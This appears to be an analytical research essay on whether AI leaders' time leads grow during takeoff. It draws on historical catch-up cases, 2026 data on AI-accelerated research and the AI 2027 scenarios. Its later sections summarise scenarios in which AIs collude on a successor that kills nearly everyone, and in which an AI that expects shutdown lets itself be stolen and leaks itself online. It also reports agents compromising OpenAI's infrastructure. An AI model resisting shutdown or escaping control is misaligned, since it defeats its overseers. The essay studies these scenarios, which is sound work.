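Catch-up has slowed as countries have approached the frontier. Japan stopped gaining on the United States in the early 1990s, and the Council of Economic Advisers reports that China's growth has fallen towards that of other emerging markets. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model predicts such a slowdown once the easiest ideas to copy run out, though Japan's financial crash and ageing population may also have contributed.

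### Nuclear weapons

Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped end the 49-month American monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium itself.

After 1949 the three measures of the American lead moved in different directions. These are approximate numbers of nuclear weapons:

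| | 1949 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 18,600 |
| Soviet Union | 1 | 1,600 |
| Absolute gap | 169 | 17,000 |
| Ratio | 170 | 12 |
| Years until the Soviet Union matched the American total | 5 or 6 | about 15 |

The Soviet Union was catching up on one of the three measures but falling behind on the other two. None of the three is a good guide to military power, because a country's first hundred bombs affect a war far more than its ten-thousandth.

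The hydrogen bomb gap was shorter, at nine or 36 months depending on which Soviet test counts. Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the final design largely by themselves. By then they had the reactors and experience they had lacked in 1945, so they could catch up faster with less help from spies.

Yet the difference in explosive power was briefly bigger during the shorter lag. The American test of November 1952 released about ten megatons, roughly 250 times as much energy as the largest Soviet explosion up to that point. The device was far too big for an aircraft to carry, so the difference wasn't a usable military advantage until 1954, when the United States had bombs it could drop. The Soviet Union tested its own the following year.

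### HMS Dreadnought

Naval technology advanced quickly in the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo writes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that newer ships outclassed those steamships about a decade later. HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that entered service in December 1906, also made existing fleets obsolete. It had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster.

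Britain had about twice as many of the older battleships as Germany, so it had the most to lose when HMS Dreadnought made them obsolete. Critics complained that the new ship let Germany restart the naval race from a nearly equal position.

The ship counts only partly support this. Germany's first comparable ship, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had seven ships of the new kind, including fast battlecruisers. In August 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany had 17. The ratio had fallen from 7:1 to 1.7:1, a little below Britain's old advantage, but the gap had doubled from six ships to 12.

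*Dreadnought* made Britain's existing ships less valuable, but Britain still had its shipyards, engineers and money, and used them to rebuild most of its lead at great expense. Even if Britain had not built *Dreadnought*, its older ships would probably have lost value before long, because the United States and Japan were already planning battleships with more heavy guns.

A similar reset could happen in AI if a new method made years of accumulated models and training data much less useful. The leader would then depend on its chips, staff and income, which the new method might not affect.

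### Semiconductors

In chipmaking, most followers dropped out. Around 25 companies could make 130-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation of the early 2000s. By 2017 only about five could make the 14- or 16-nanometre generation. In August 2018 one of them, GlobalFoundries, gave up developing the next major generation, which left TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States.

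Chip technology wasn't speeding up during these years, and by some measures it was slowing down, so this period doesn't show that rapid progress leaves followers behind. But staying competitive became much more expensive. A leading factory cost a few billion dollars around 2000 and well over ten billion by the late 2010s, so a company needed enormous sales to pay for one.

Having fewer rivals didn't protect Intel's lead in chip manufacturing. The company was ahead in the early 2010s, but its 10-nanometre process didn't reach high-volume production until 2019, about three years late. TSMC, which had started mass production on a comparable process in 2018, took the lead.

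Companies that stopped making the most advanced chips could sometimes still buy them. AMD, which designs processors, spun off its factories in 2009 and later bought its most advanced chips from TSMC. A company that can't build the best technology can keep up as long as the leader will sell to it.

Restrictions on equipment sales seem to have slowed China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, without stopping it. SMIC couldn't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines from ASML, which supplies the leader, TSMC. Using older equipment, it was making chips of the 7-nanometre class by 2022, about four years after TSMC.

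### Did industry share its gains more widely than farming?

In *Outside View of Singularity* (Overcoming Bias, 2008), Hanson argues that early adopters have gained less from each successive jump in the world's growth rate. He therefore expects the next jump to create only moderate inequality, and thinks an AI in somebody's basement is very unlikely to take over the world.

Hanson's claim is only about how much the first group gains over others who could adopt the same innovation. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he writes that people who adopted farming, and later industry, quickly displaced and dominated those who carried on as before.

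There is some support for the idea that farming and industry spread differently. In *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, Heller quotes the archaeologist Stephen Shennan, who argues that farming spread because farmers had more surviving children and colonised new land. Factories spread more often by imitation. Germans and Japanese, for example, industrialised without British settlers replacing them.

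One of Hanson's three reasons for the trend is that fewer human generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. If a head start lasts for about one doubling, a family or tribe with a small advantage has fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. The doubling times below are Hanson's (he uses population doublings for hunting and gathering). The other columns assume 25-year generations and a group that grows 1% more than its rivals each generation.

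| Way of life | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Relative gain in one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 10,000 | Total displacement |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 43% |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | 0.6% |

This reason may not apply to AI, and Hanson concedes that it is sensitive to changes in generation time. A company can copy an AI system in minutes or hours. If the economy doubled every month and AI systems could copy themselves every hour, there would be about 720 generations per doubling, and a 1% advantage per generation would compound to about 1,300-fold. Chips would run out long before the advantage grew that large, but the trend towards fewer generations per doubling would have reversed.

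Another reason is that people have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its discoverers displacing everyone else. In their 2008 debate on AI takeoff, Hanson and Yudkowsky list many factors that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson thinks leaks and shared standards are most of the reason farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all the others. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, the feedback that could drive an AI takeoff.

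A reader of Hanson's original post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. Even so, rivals can learn from the outputs of any model the company sells.

The last reason is that trading partners rise together. Hanson's example is that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. Maddison's estimates don't support this for 1700 to 1870. Britain's output rose from about 16% to about 38% of the rest of Western Europe's, a 2.4-fold increase, while Western Europe's output rose from 28% to 49% of the rest of the world's, an increase of about 1.7-fold.

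The example works better over a longer period, because Britain later lost ground. The main industrial nations produced about 45% of world output by 1900, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*. By Maddison's estimates, Britain produced only about a fifth of that. Population growth also inflates Britain's earlier gains. But Hanson's conclusion depends on which countries we compare, since the shift to industry looks widely shared if the follower is Germany but very unequal if it is Mali.

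Evidence about the shift to farming is even thinner. In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) use house sizes to argue that wealth stayed fairly equal for a long time after farming began. Their evidence concerns differences between households, so it can't show how much the first farmers gained over later ones or over foragers.

Any trend based on only a few transitions is fragile. Hanson himself estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern of growth would not continue. Yudkowsky asked whether the causes of the earlier transitions are still at work, and thought nobody should be surprised if the pattern broke.

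### How far the cases apply to AI

Across these cases, the followers that caught up could already do most of what the leader did. Germany had skilled metalworkers and the Soviet Union had good physicists, while Mali in 1800 had little chance of building a cotton industry from a stolen plan. This pattern fits the economists' idea of absorptive capacity, that followers need related knowledge to use what they learn from others, better than a simple rule that a bigger gap brings faster catch-up. By that standard, today's leading AI developers resemble Britain and Germany more than Britain and Mali, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods.

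Faster change also didn't have a consistent effect on time leads. The follower's lag was shorter for the fusion bomb than for the fission bomb, during a period when the frontier was moving quickly. Most chipmakers fell permanently behind when the frontier was moving no faster than before. In both cases, the followers' resources seem to have mattered more than the leader's speed.

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the Manhattan Project and *Dreadnought* because those leads were large and important, and forget most projects that were briefly ahead. Hanson gives the example of Doug Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team building computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team had some of the right ideas decades early, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. A list of famous leads would omit projects like this, which would make self-reinforcing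 leads look more common than they are.

The bias may also work in the opposite direction, making catching up look easier than it is. When a leader completely displaces its rivals, there may be nobody left to compare it with, so the rivalries with good records on both sides are mostly ones in which the follower survived.

The largest difference between these periods and an AI takeoff is speed. By Hanson's figures, the shift from farming to industry made the world economy grow about 60 times as fast, but it took a few centuries, so followers had time to train workers, change their laws and build factories. In Gan's model, an AI takeoff lasts 18 months. Germany took longer than that just to build *Nassau* after laying its keel in 1907, and nearly all the other lags described here were also longer. If followers' lags stayed at their historical lengths, the leader would usually finish its takeoff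 before followers caught up.

AI followers have been much quicker so far, and the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leaders. Followers might fall further behind if they needed new data centres to keep up, because these take years to build and AI research can speed up without them.

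## Whether AI-driven research speed has stayed with the leader

Trailing AI developers have kept up with the leader so far, but until recently people did nearly all the research at both. As AI does more of the research, the developer with the best AI could start to improve faster than the rest. In the takeoff models, that developer's time lead lasts if it keeps the speed-up to itself and shrinks if all developers get the speed-up at once.

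In practice, each new model helps both the company that built it and that company's rivals. The company's own researchers can use the model for weeks or months before anyone outside does. Once the company releases it, rivals can rent it, imitate it or train their own models on its outputs.

OpenAI seems to have had a short head start of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts its median researcher's daily AI use, priced at what a customer would pay, which rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, guesses that staff got access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model was out by 6 September, so if the guess is right, OpenAI had it to itself for about six weeks.

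Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and its owner uses it for six weeks before renting it out. In that time the owner does twelve weeks' work at the old pace, while a rival does six. Once the rival rents the model and speeds up too, it needs three weeks to do the work it missed. The advantage lasts longer if the owner always has a better model in-house. If the internal model makes research 2.2 times as fast and the rented one makes it twice as fast, the rival falls about five weeks further behind each year.

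The follower also has to pay for the rented model. At $600 a day, a researcher uses about $150,000 worth of AI in a working year, and one in ten of OpenAI's researchers uses more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI pays only for the computing power to run its own model, while a rival renting it pays closer to the list price. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running models could reinforce each other.

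But OpenAI couldn't use its newest models freely. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra, its best model, to more secure environments, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to that kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers continued their work by moving most of that computing power to other models.

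### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

If Claude had taken 26% of the work off people's hands and nothing else had changed, they would have had 74% as much left to do, and research could have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the less important tasks. The share also depends heavily on the measure. In May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software.

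OpenAI added up the hours its agents spent running, divided by eight to get workdays, and compared the total with its researchers' workdays. In mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

An hour of agent time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's time, and one person can run several agents at once. Researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had many more chips by then. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures, because the parts of research hardest to automate will hold back the rest.

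Other companies probably have a similar speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that by spring 2026, AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at those two companies and at Google and Meta. If several leading developers each have a private speed-up of about the same size, it does little to widen the gaps between them, though it could still widen their lead over everyone else.

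### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from an outside organisation, METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

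Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

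Anthropic had been a little more cautious, putting the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

These estimates also bear on an argument about how much a more productive staff speeds up AI progress. Earlier in the year, Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace would require AI to raise productivity about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers' work five times as fast would be enough. METR's estimate fits Redwood's guess better, unless AI became vastly more useful to Anthropic's staff within a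 few months.

METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic has sped up more than the field. If both had started at 14 points a year, the recent trend on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic would now be gaining about seven points a year on the field. But METR offers two other explanations, neither of which requires Anthropic's research to have sped up more than its rivals'. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

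Anthropic had also been behind, lagging on Epoch AI's index before its scores appeared to jump after it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the company may simply have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times the size, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months. Todd doubted that AI had already made Anthropic's research three times as fast. METR's later finding about compute covers a longer period, so it doesn't rule out Todd's explanation of that one jump.

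Anthropic clearly thinks its rivals could use what it knows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Did the gaps widen?

AI progress first sped up well before AI was doing much of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, because of reasoning models.

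That speed-up spread quickly. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in January 2025. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index and that anyone could download. By then OpenAI had a much stronger model, o3, but rivals clearly had the method too.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to compare three followers with the frontier on the days OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The points are the gap in score between OpenAI's new model and the follower's best model at the time. The months are the time since another developer first released a model at least as good as the follower's best.

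| Follower | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.3 points; 4 months | 0.3 points; none | 1.6 points; none |
| Anthropic | 5.3 points; 4 months | 3.8 points; 4 months | 2.0 points; 2 months |
| Best Chinese model | 4.2 points; 4 months | 7.3 points; 8 months | 6.6 points; 5 months |

The leading American developers drew closer together over these eight months. The lead switched between OpenAI and Google four times from November to April. These figures leave out OpenAI's more expensive Pro models, which would add about half a point to its December lead and one point to its April lead. Even with those models included, Anthropic would be closer to the leader in April than in August.

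The best Chinese models fell further behind in late 2025 and then recovered some of the ground. Downloadable models, most of the best of which are Chinese, followed a similar path. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that their average lag since January was a month longer than Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. This slight increase seems more consistent with followers waiting for each release and then taking about as long as before to match it. If the acceleration had reached everyone at once, the lag in months should have shrunk.

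None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155 to 166, and the intervals for its closest rivals mostly overlap with that range. Two of Epoch AI's datasets give Gemini 3 Pro scores that are half a point apart. The measured lag also jumps whenever somebody releases a model. The Chinese lag was eight months in December, but it would have looked much shorter in late July, just after Alibaba released a strong model.

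On other tests, however, the American lead over China shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Some of that narrowing could have happened even if China had stayed the same number of months behind, because scores bunch together near the maximum.

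The index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis was also encouraging for followers in the summer of 2026. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model announced on 16 July, ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat the OpenAI model on 19 of 35 tests published by its developer, Moonshot AI, and the Anthropic model on 12. However, Moonshot could choose which tests to publish, and the ranking doesn't show how far Kimi K3 was behind the top two.

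The zero on Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, so we can't convert a gap in points into a capability ratio without knowing how much capability each point represents. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, then April's 6.6-point gap means the best American model was about 1.8 times as useful for research as the best Chinese one. If each point adds only 3%, it was about 1.2 times as useful.

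### Other explanations for the gaps

More computing power hasn't reliably produced a bigger lead, although a shortage of chips might explain why followers lag. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's by Stanford's figures, which exclude Chinese government spending. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released less than six months later that scored only two points lower. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took perhaps 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly below it. The estimates for the American models are speculative, but they suggest that followers have made up for much of their shortage of chips with better methods, some of them copied.

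Limits on copying could explain why Chinese developers fell behind while American ones became more closely matched. American companies can buy the same chips and hire each other's staff more easily, while Chinese companies have to rely more on published papers and on models they can download or rent. These differences would produce the pattern in the table even if AI had no effect on research speed.

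Release timing is harder to deal with, because these gaps run from one release date to the next. The follower could therefore appear to be catching up while the leader's private advantage grows. Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for three months before release and the follower waits only one month. If the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the follower finished its model six months after the leader. If the leader then starts holding models back for five months, and the follower still finishes six months behind, the measured gap falls to two months.

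The timing of the data also makes it hard to test the effect of AI-driven research. Epoch AI's comparison between open and closed models dates from May 2026. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work led by Claude was still under 1% in February, and until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. Models released in spring came mostly from research done before either change. If AI-driven research has begun to favour the leader, the effect should appear in models released from late 2026 onwards, and it would be clearest in scores for the companies' unreleased models.

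## How scenario forecasts turn months of lead into capability gaps

Scenario writers don't yet have data on AI-driven research, so they have to assume how far behind the followers start and how much faster the leader's research becomes. In *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a takeoff in 2027. Its competitors start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. By August 2027 it is only two months behind but much worse off, because OpenBrain now makes far more progress in a month.

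### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures this speed-up with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

Multiplying a lead by the multiplier converts it into human research time. If the leader is two months ahead and has had a multiplier of 10 throughout, those two months contain as much research as human researchers would do in 20 months.

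In the scenario, the multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which make up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. So a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast, and a two-month lead equals about ten months of progress at the normal pace.

The multiplier compares researchers with and without AI who are working on the same problems. Those problems may be harder than last year's, so "20 months of human research" may be less progress than was made in the previous 20 months. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but still achieves very little because algorithms are already about as efficient as they can be.

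Lifland says the original timelines model wrongly assumed that AI which doubled the speed of research would also double the rate of software progress. As a result, it overestimated the rate of progress before full coding automation. The takeoff model avoided this error by first estimating how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then dividing that time by the multiplier.

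Another complication is that the multiplier usually rises during the lead. In August 2027, OpenBrain has a two-month lead and a multiplier of 25, up from 10 in June. If the multiplier rose smoothly in between, the lead is worth about 33 months of human research, not the 50 months found by multiplying 25 by two.

### OpenBrain's lead over China

The table applies the conversion to the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent. The last column assumes the multiplier rises smoothly between the dates with published figures.

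| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's lag | Lag in human research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months | 2.7 years |
| October 2027 | 70 | 2 months | 8 years |
| November 2027 (race ending) | 250 | 3 months | 20 years |

The November multiplier comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the scenario and estimates how long human researchers would need for each stage of the takeoff. Three months before November, OpenBrain had just built an AI that could do the job of its best human researcher. By November, it has one that is vastly better than any human researcher. The forecast's median estimate is that humans alone would take 19 years to get from the first to the second, so the last row is about what the forecast's figures imply.

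In August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. DeepCent is therefore following OpenBrain's path two months late, even though its research that month is less than half as fast as OpenBrain's.

By then, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyberwar. They draw up plans to seize trailing American companies' data centres and to attack Chinese ones. China considers another theft, or action against Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from.

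*AI 2027* then splits into two endings, after OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In the race ending, the company keeps using the model. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down because the United States is winning. Even with a lead of about 20 years of human research, the United States never gets a quick victory. DeepCent has a mildly superhuman AI by early 2028, and both countries build robot armies. The Chinese AI still has something to bargain with, and in 2029 the two sides' AIs agree on a joint successor that later kills nearly everyone.

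In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts its model down and replaces it with a safer one. Its research multiplier falls from 70 to 20, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain's lead in October was eight years in research time, but DeepCent closed it in about two calendar months because it was also moving fast.

In November, while DeepCent is still catching up, the government forces five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. If DeepCent is on the same path, it is only about two weeks behind, but at those speeds two weeks of progress would take human researchers about seven years.

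### What the authors assumed

The initial gaps are assumptions, and so is OpenBrain keeping most of its speed-up to itself. The company keeps its best models in-house through the first half of 2027, while rivals have to build their own. In July it releases a cheaper model that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Rivals could presumably rent this model to speed up their research, but the story doesn't describe them gaining on OpenBrain as a result.

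Theft narrows the gap considerably. In February 2027 Chinese spies take under two hours to copy OpenBrain's latest model, which can triple the pace of research. Without the theft, DeepCent might have stayed six months behind. Its lag in August would then have been worth about 4.7 years of human research instead of 2.7, and its AI would have multiplied its research speed by about 3.5 instead of 10.

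OpenBrain's American rivals, which steal nothing, seem to be further behind than China. The systems they release in July are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. They may have better models in-house, but China's two-month gap in August still depends more on a successful theft than on DeepCent's own research.

After the theft, DeepCent's main handicap is a shortage of chips. In August it has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain has 20%. AI 2027 suggests elsewhere that a project with 5% of the computing power would do research about 5% as fast. By that rule, DeepCent would do research half as fast as OpenBrain and fall another two weeks behind every month. A two-month lag in August would grow to three and a half months by November, close to the three-month lag in the race ending.

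The slowdown ending fits this rule less well. DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's chips, so it should fall about seven weeks behind between December and February, but by the stated multipliers it would fall only about two weeks behind. OpenBrain is devoting a lot of its resources to safety at the time, which might explain some of the difference. But American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent's progress by 40% by February, which should, if anything, lengthen its lag.

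AI 2027 bases these gaps on judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, rather than on a model of competition. Its *Takeoff Forecast* and *Timelines Forecast* cover only the leading project, with the latter estimating when that project will build a superhuman coder. Using judgement is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but readers can't treat DeepCent's two-month lag as a result.

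AI 2027 includes a model of takeoff speed, but uses it mostly as a sanity check on the story. The model is very uncertain and relies heavily on intuition. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the model's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, while the scenario reaches it in December 2027. The model's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. A two-month lead would be most of the takeoff at the early end of that interval and would hardly matter at the late end.

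### The August lead under other assumptions

The scenario also assumes that AI research is far from running out of improvements. According to the scenario, if human science would reach its limits in another five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

The table shows how OpenBrain's August lead changes under three sets of assumptions. In the first row, DeepCent stays exactly two months behind, and OpenBrain's multiplier rises in December to 2,000, the forecast's figure for superintelligence. In the second row, both companies have OpenBrain's multiplier from August onwards, perhaps because DeepCent can rent OpenBrain's best model. In the third row, DeepCent is again two months behind, but no more improvements are possible once OpenBrain has made another five years' worth. Each cell gives the gap in human research time, followed by the time DeepCent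 needs to reach OpenBrain's current level.

| Assumption | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private speed-up | 2.7 years; 2 months | 8 years; 2 months | 80 years; 2 months |
| Shared speed-up | 2.7 years; 6 weeks | 2.7 years; 2 weeks | 2.7 years; 12 hours |
| Early plateau | 2.7 years; 2 months | 5 years; 6 weeks | No gap |

The same lead in August can thus become a lead of 80 years of research, 12 hours, or nothing by December. The 80-year figure probably overstates the difference in ability, since each year of research adds less as improvements get harder to find. Even so, the rows would stay in the same order, which depends entirely on who gets the speed-up and when it ends.

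Even partial sharing would slow the gap's growth. If DeepCent had 90% of OpenBrain's multiplier from August onwards, the gap in research time would still grow, but much more slowly than in the first row. By October it would be about 3.5 years, which DeepCent could cover in about three weeks at the speed it would have then.

### How the real race compares

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about China's lag than about competition among American companies. It has China six months behind in mid-2026, close to the five months that Epoch AI's scores gave for April. But every rival in the scenario starts at least three months behind the leader, while by the same scores Google was level with OpenAI in April and Anthropic was two months behind.

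The multiplier also looks roughly on schedule. METR guesses that AI alone had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026. If algorithms supply half of progress, as the scenario assumes, that speedup implies a multiplier of about 2.4. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier in January 2027 is 2 with its older model and 3 with its new one. The match could be luck, because METR's figure is partly a guess and measures gains on well-defined tasks.

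If Anthropic's American rivals have similar multipliers, though, the scenario's central assumption about the leader holds only against China.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the group's *AI 2027* scenario with two strong American rivals, each only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. China is still more than six months behind until it steals a model.

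The American companies are only a month apart, but by late summer both of OpenBrain's rivals are falling further behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, has more computing power than OpenBrain, but for a time it insists that its AI reason in readable text, which is less efficient. The two rivals merge in October.

The largest change comes when OpenBrain's own AI, expecting the company to shut it down, deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal it. Within weeks, DeepCent has the best system in the world, and the United States is behind for the first time. OpenBrain has lost a lead that it could have turned into years of research. In November the AI also leaks itself onto the internet, so any government with enough chips can run it.

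This version has several developers, but the writers still chose the gaps between them. They also changed how OpenBrain's AI reacts to the threat of a shutdown, so we can't attribute the different outcome to closer competition alone.

### Later forecasts from the same group

The AI Futures Project replaced its original forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025) in December 2025. According to Lifland, the new model accounts for growth in computing power and diminishing returns to research, and it treats coding and research judgement separately. It still follows one company at the frontier. It can suggest how quickly that company's multiplier will rise, but users have to supply their own estimate of how far behind the followers will be.

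About three months later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software engineering staff moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A takeoff might therefore begin sooner, which affects the likely size of the lead only indirectly, by giving rivals less time to catch up or fall back beforehand.

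The original scenario was also meant to be fast. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In a slower takeoff, the same two-month lag would mean a smaller capability gap at each date.

AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the centre of the plan as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. The deal is meant to stop either of the two competing countries from turning a small lead into a large one.

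The treaty does this partly by slowing research. At a multiplier of 2, a six-month lead amounts to a year of human research, compared with 25 years at a multiplier of 50. The plan also relies on the two countries being very open with each other about AI research, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Lawfare. If that openness also spreads useful ideas, it would shorten the follower's lag. The economy would still grow by roughly 100% a year under the plan.

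### Scenarios with other starting points

In *AI 2027*, fast progress and concentrated power occur together, because the company with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats the two separately. It describes five scenarios and places them on a chart by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. The positions are approximate, and the paper doesn't define either scale precisely, so the chart can't show how many months ahead the leader is.

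The chart is still a useful check on *AI 2027* because it allows for fast progress by many developers. CFG expects that AI may speed up its own development and make years of advances in months. The chart uses its other axis to show whether one developer gets all of that speed-up.

One of CFG's scenarios is a plateau, in which a shortage of data limits progress and AI agents learn to cheat on the tests that train them. In 2026, the models in this scenario still make basic reasoning mistakes. Actual progress in 2026 has been much faster, but a later plateau is still possible, and it would let followers catch up, as the third row of the table shows.

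Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether the United States and its allies act against the export-control loopholes and distillation that have helped China stay close, so policy determines the size of the lead. Anthropic is arguing about the lag itself, before a multiplier like the one in *AI 2027* turns it into a capability gap.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, far longer than any lead OpenBrain has over DeepCent in AI 2027. OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. At that speed, with a 12-month lead, it would have reached superintelligence three months before DeepCent built its first superhuman coder.

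## Which kind of lead would be decisive

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is fewer months behind OpenBrain by October 2027 than in mid-2026, but much further behind in human research time. Whether OpenBrain is in a stronger position depends on what would decide a conflict between them: the capability ratio, the absolute gap or the time lead.

### Ratios and differences

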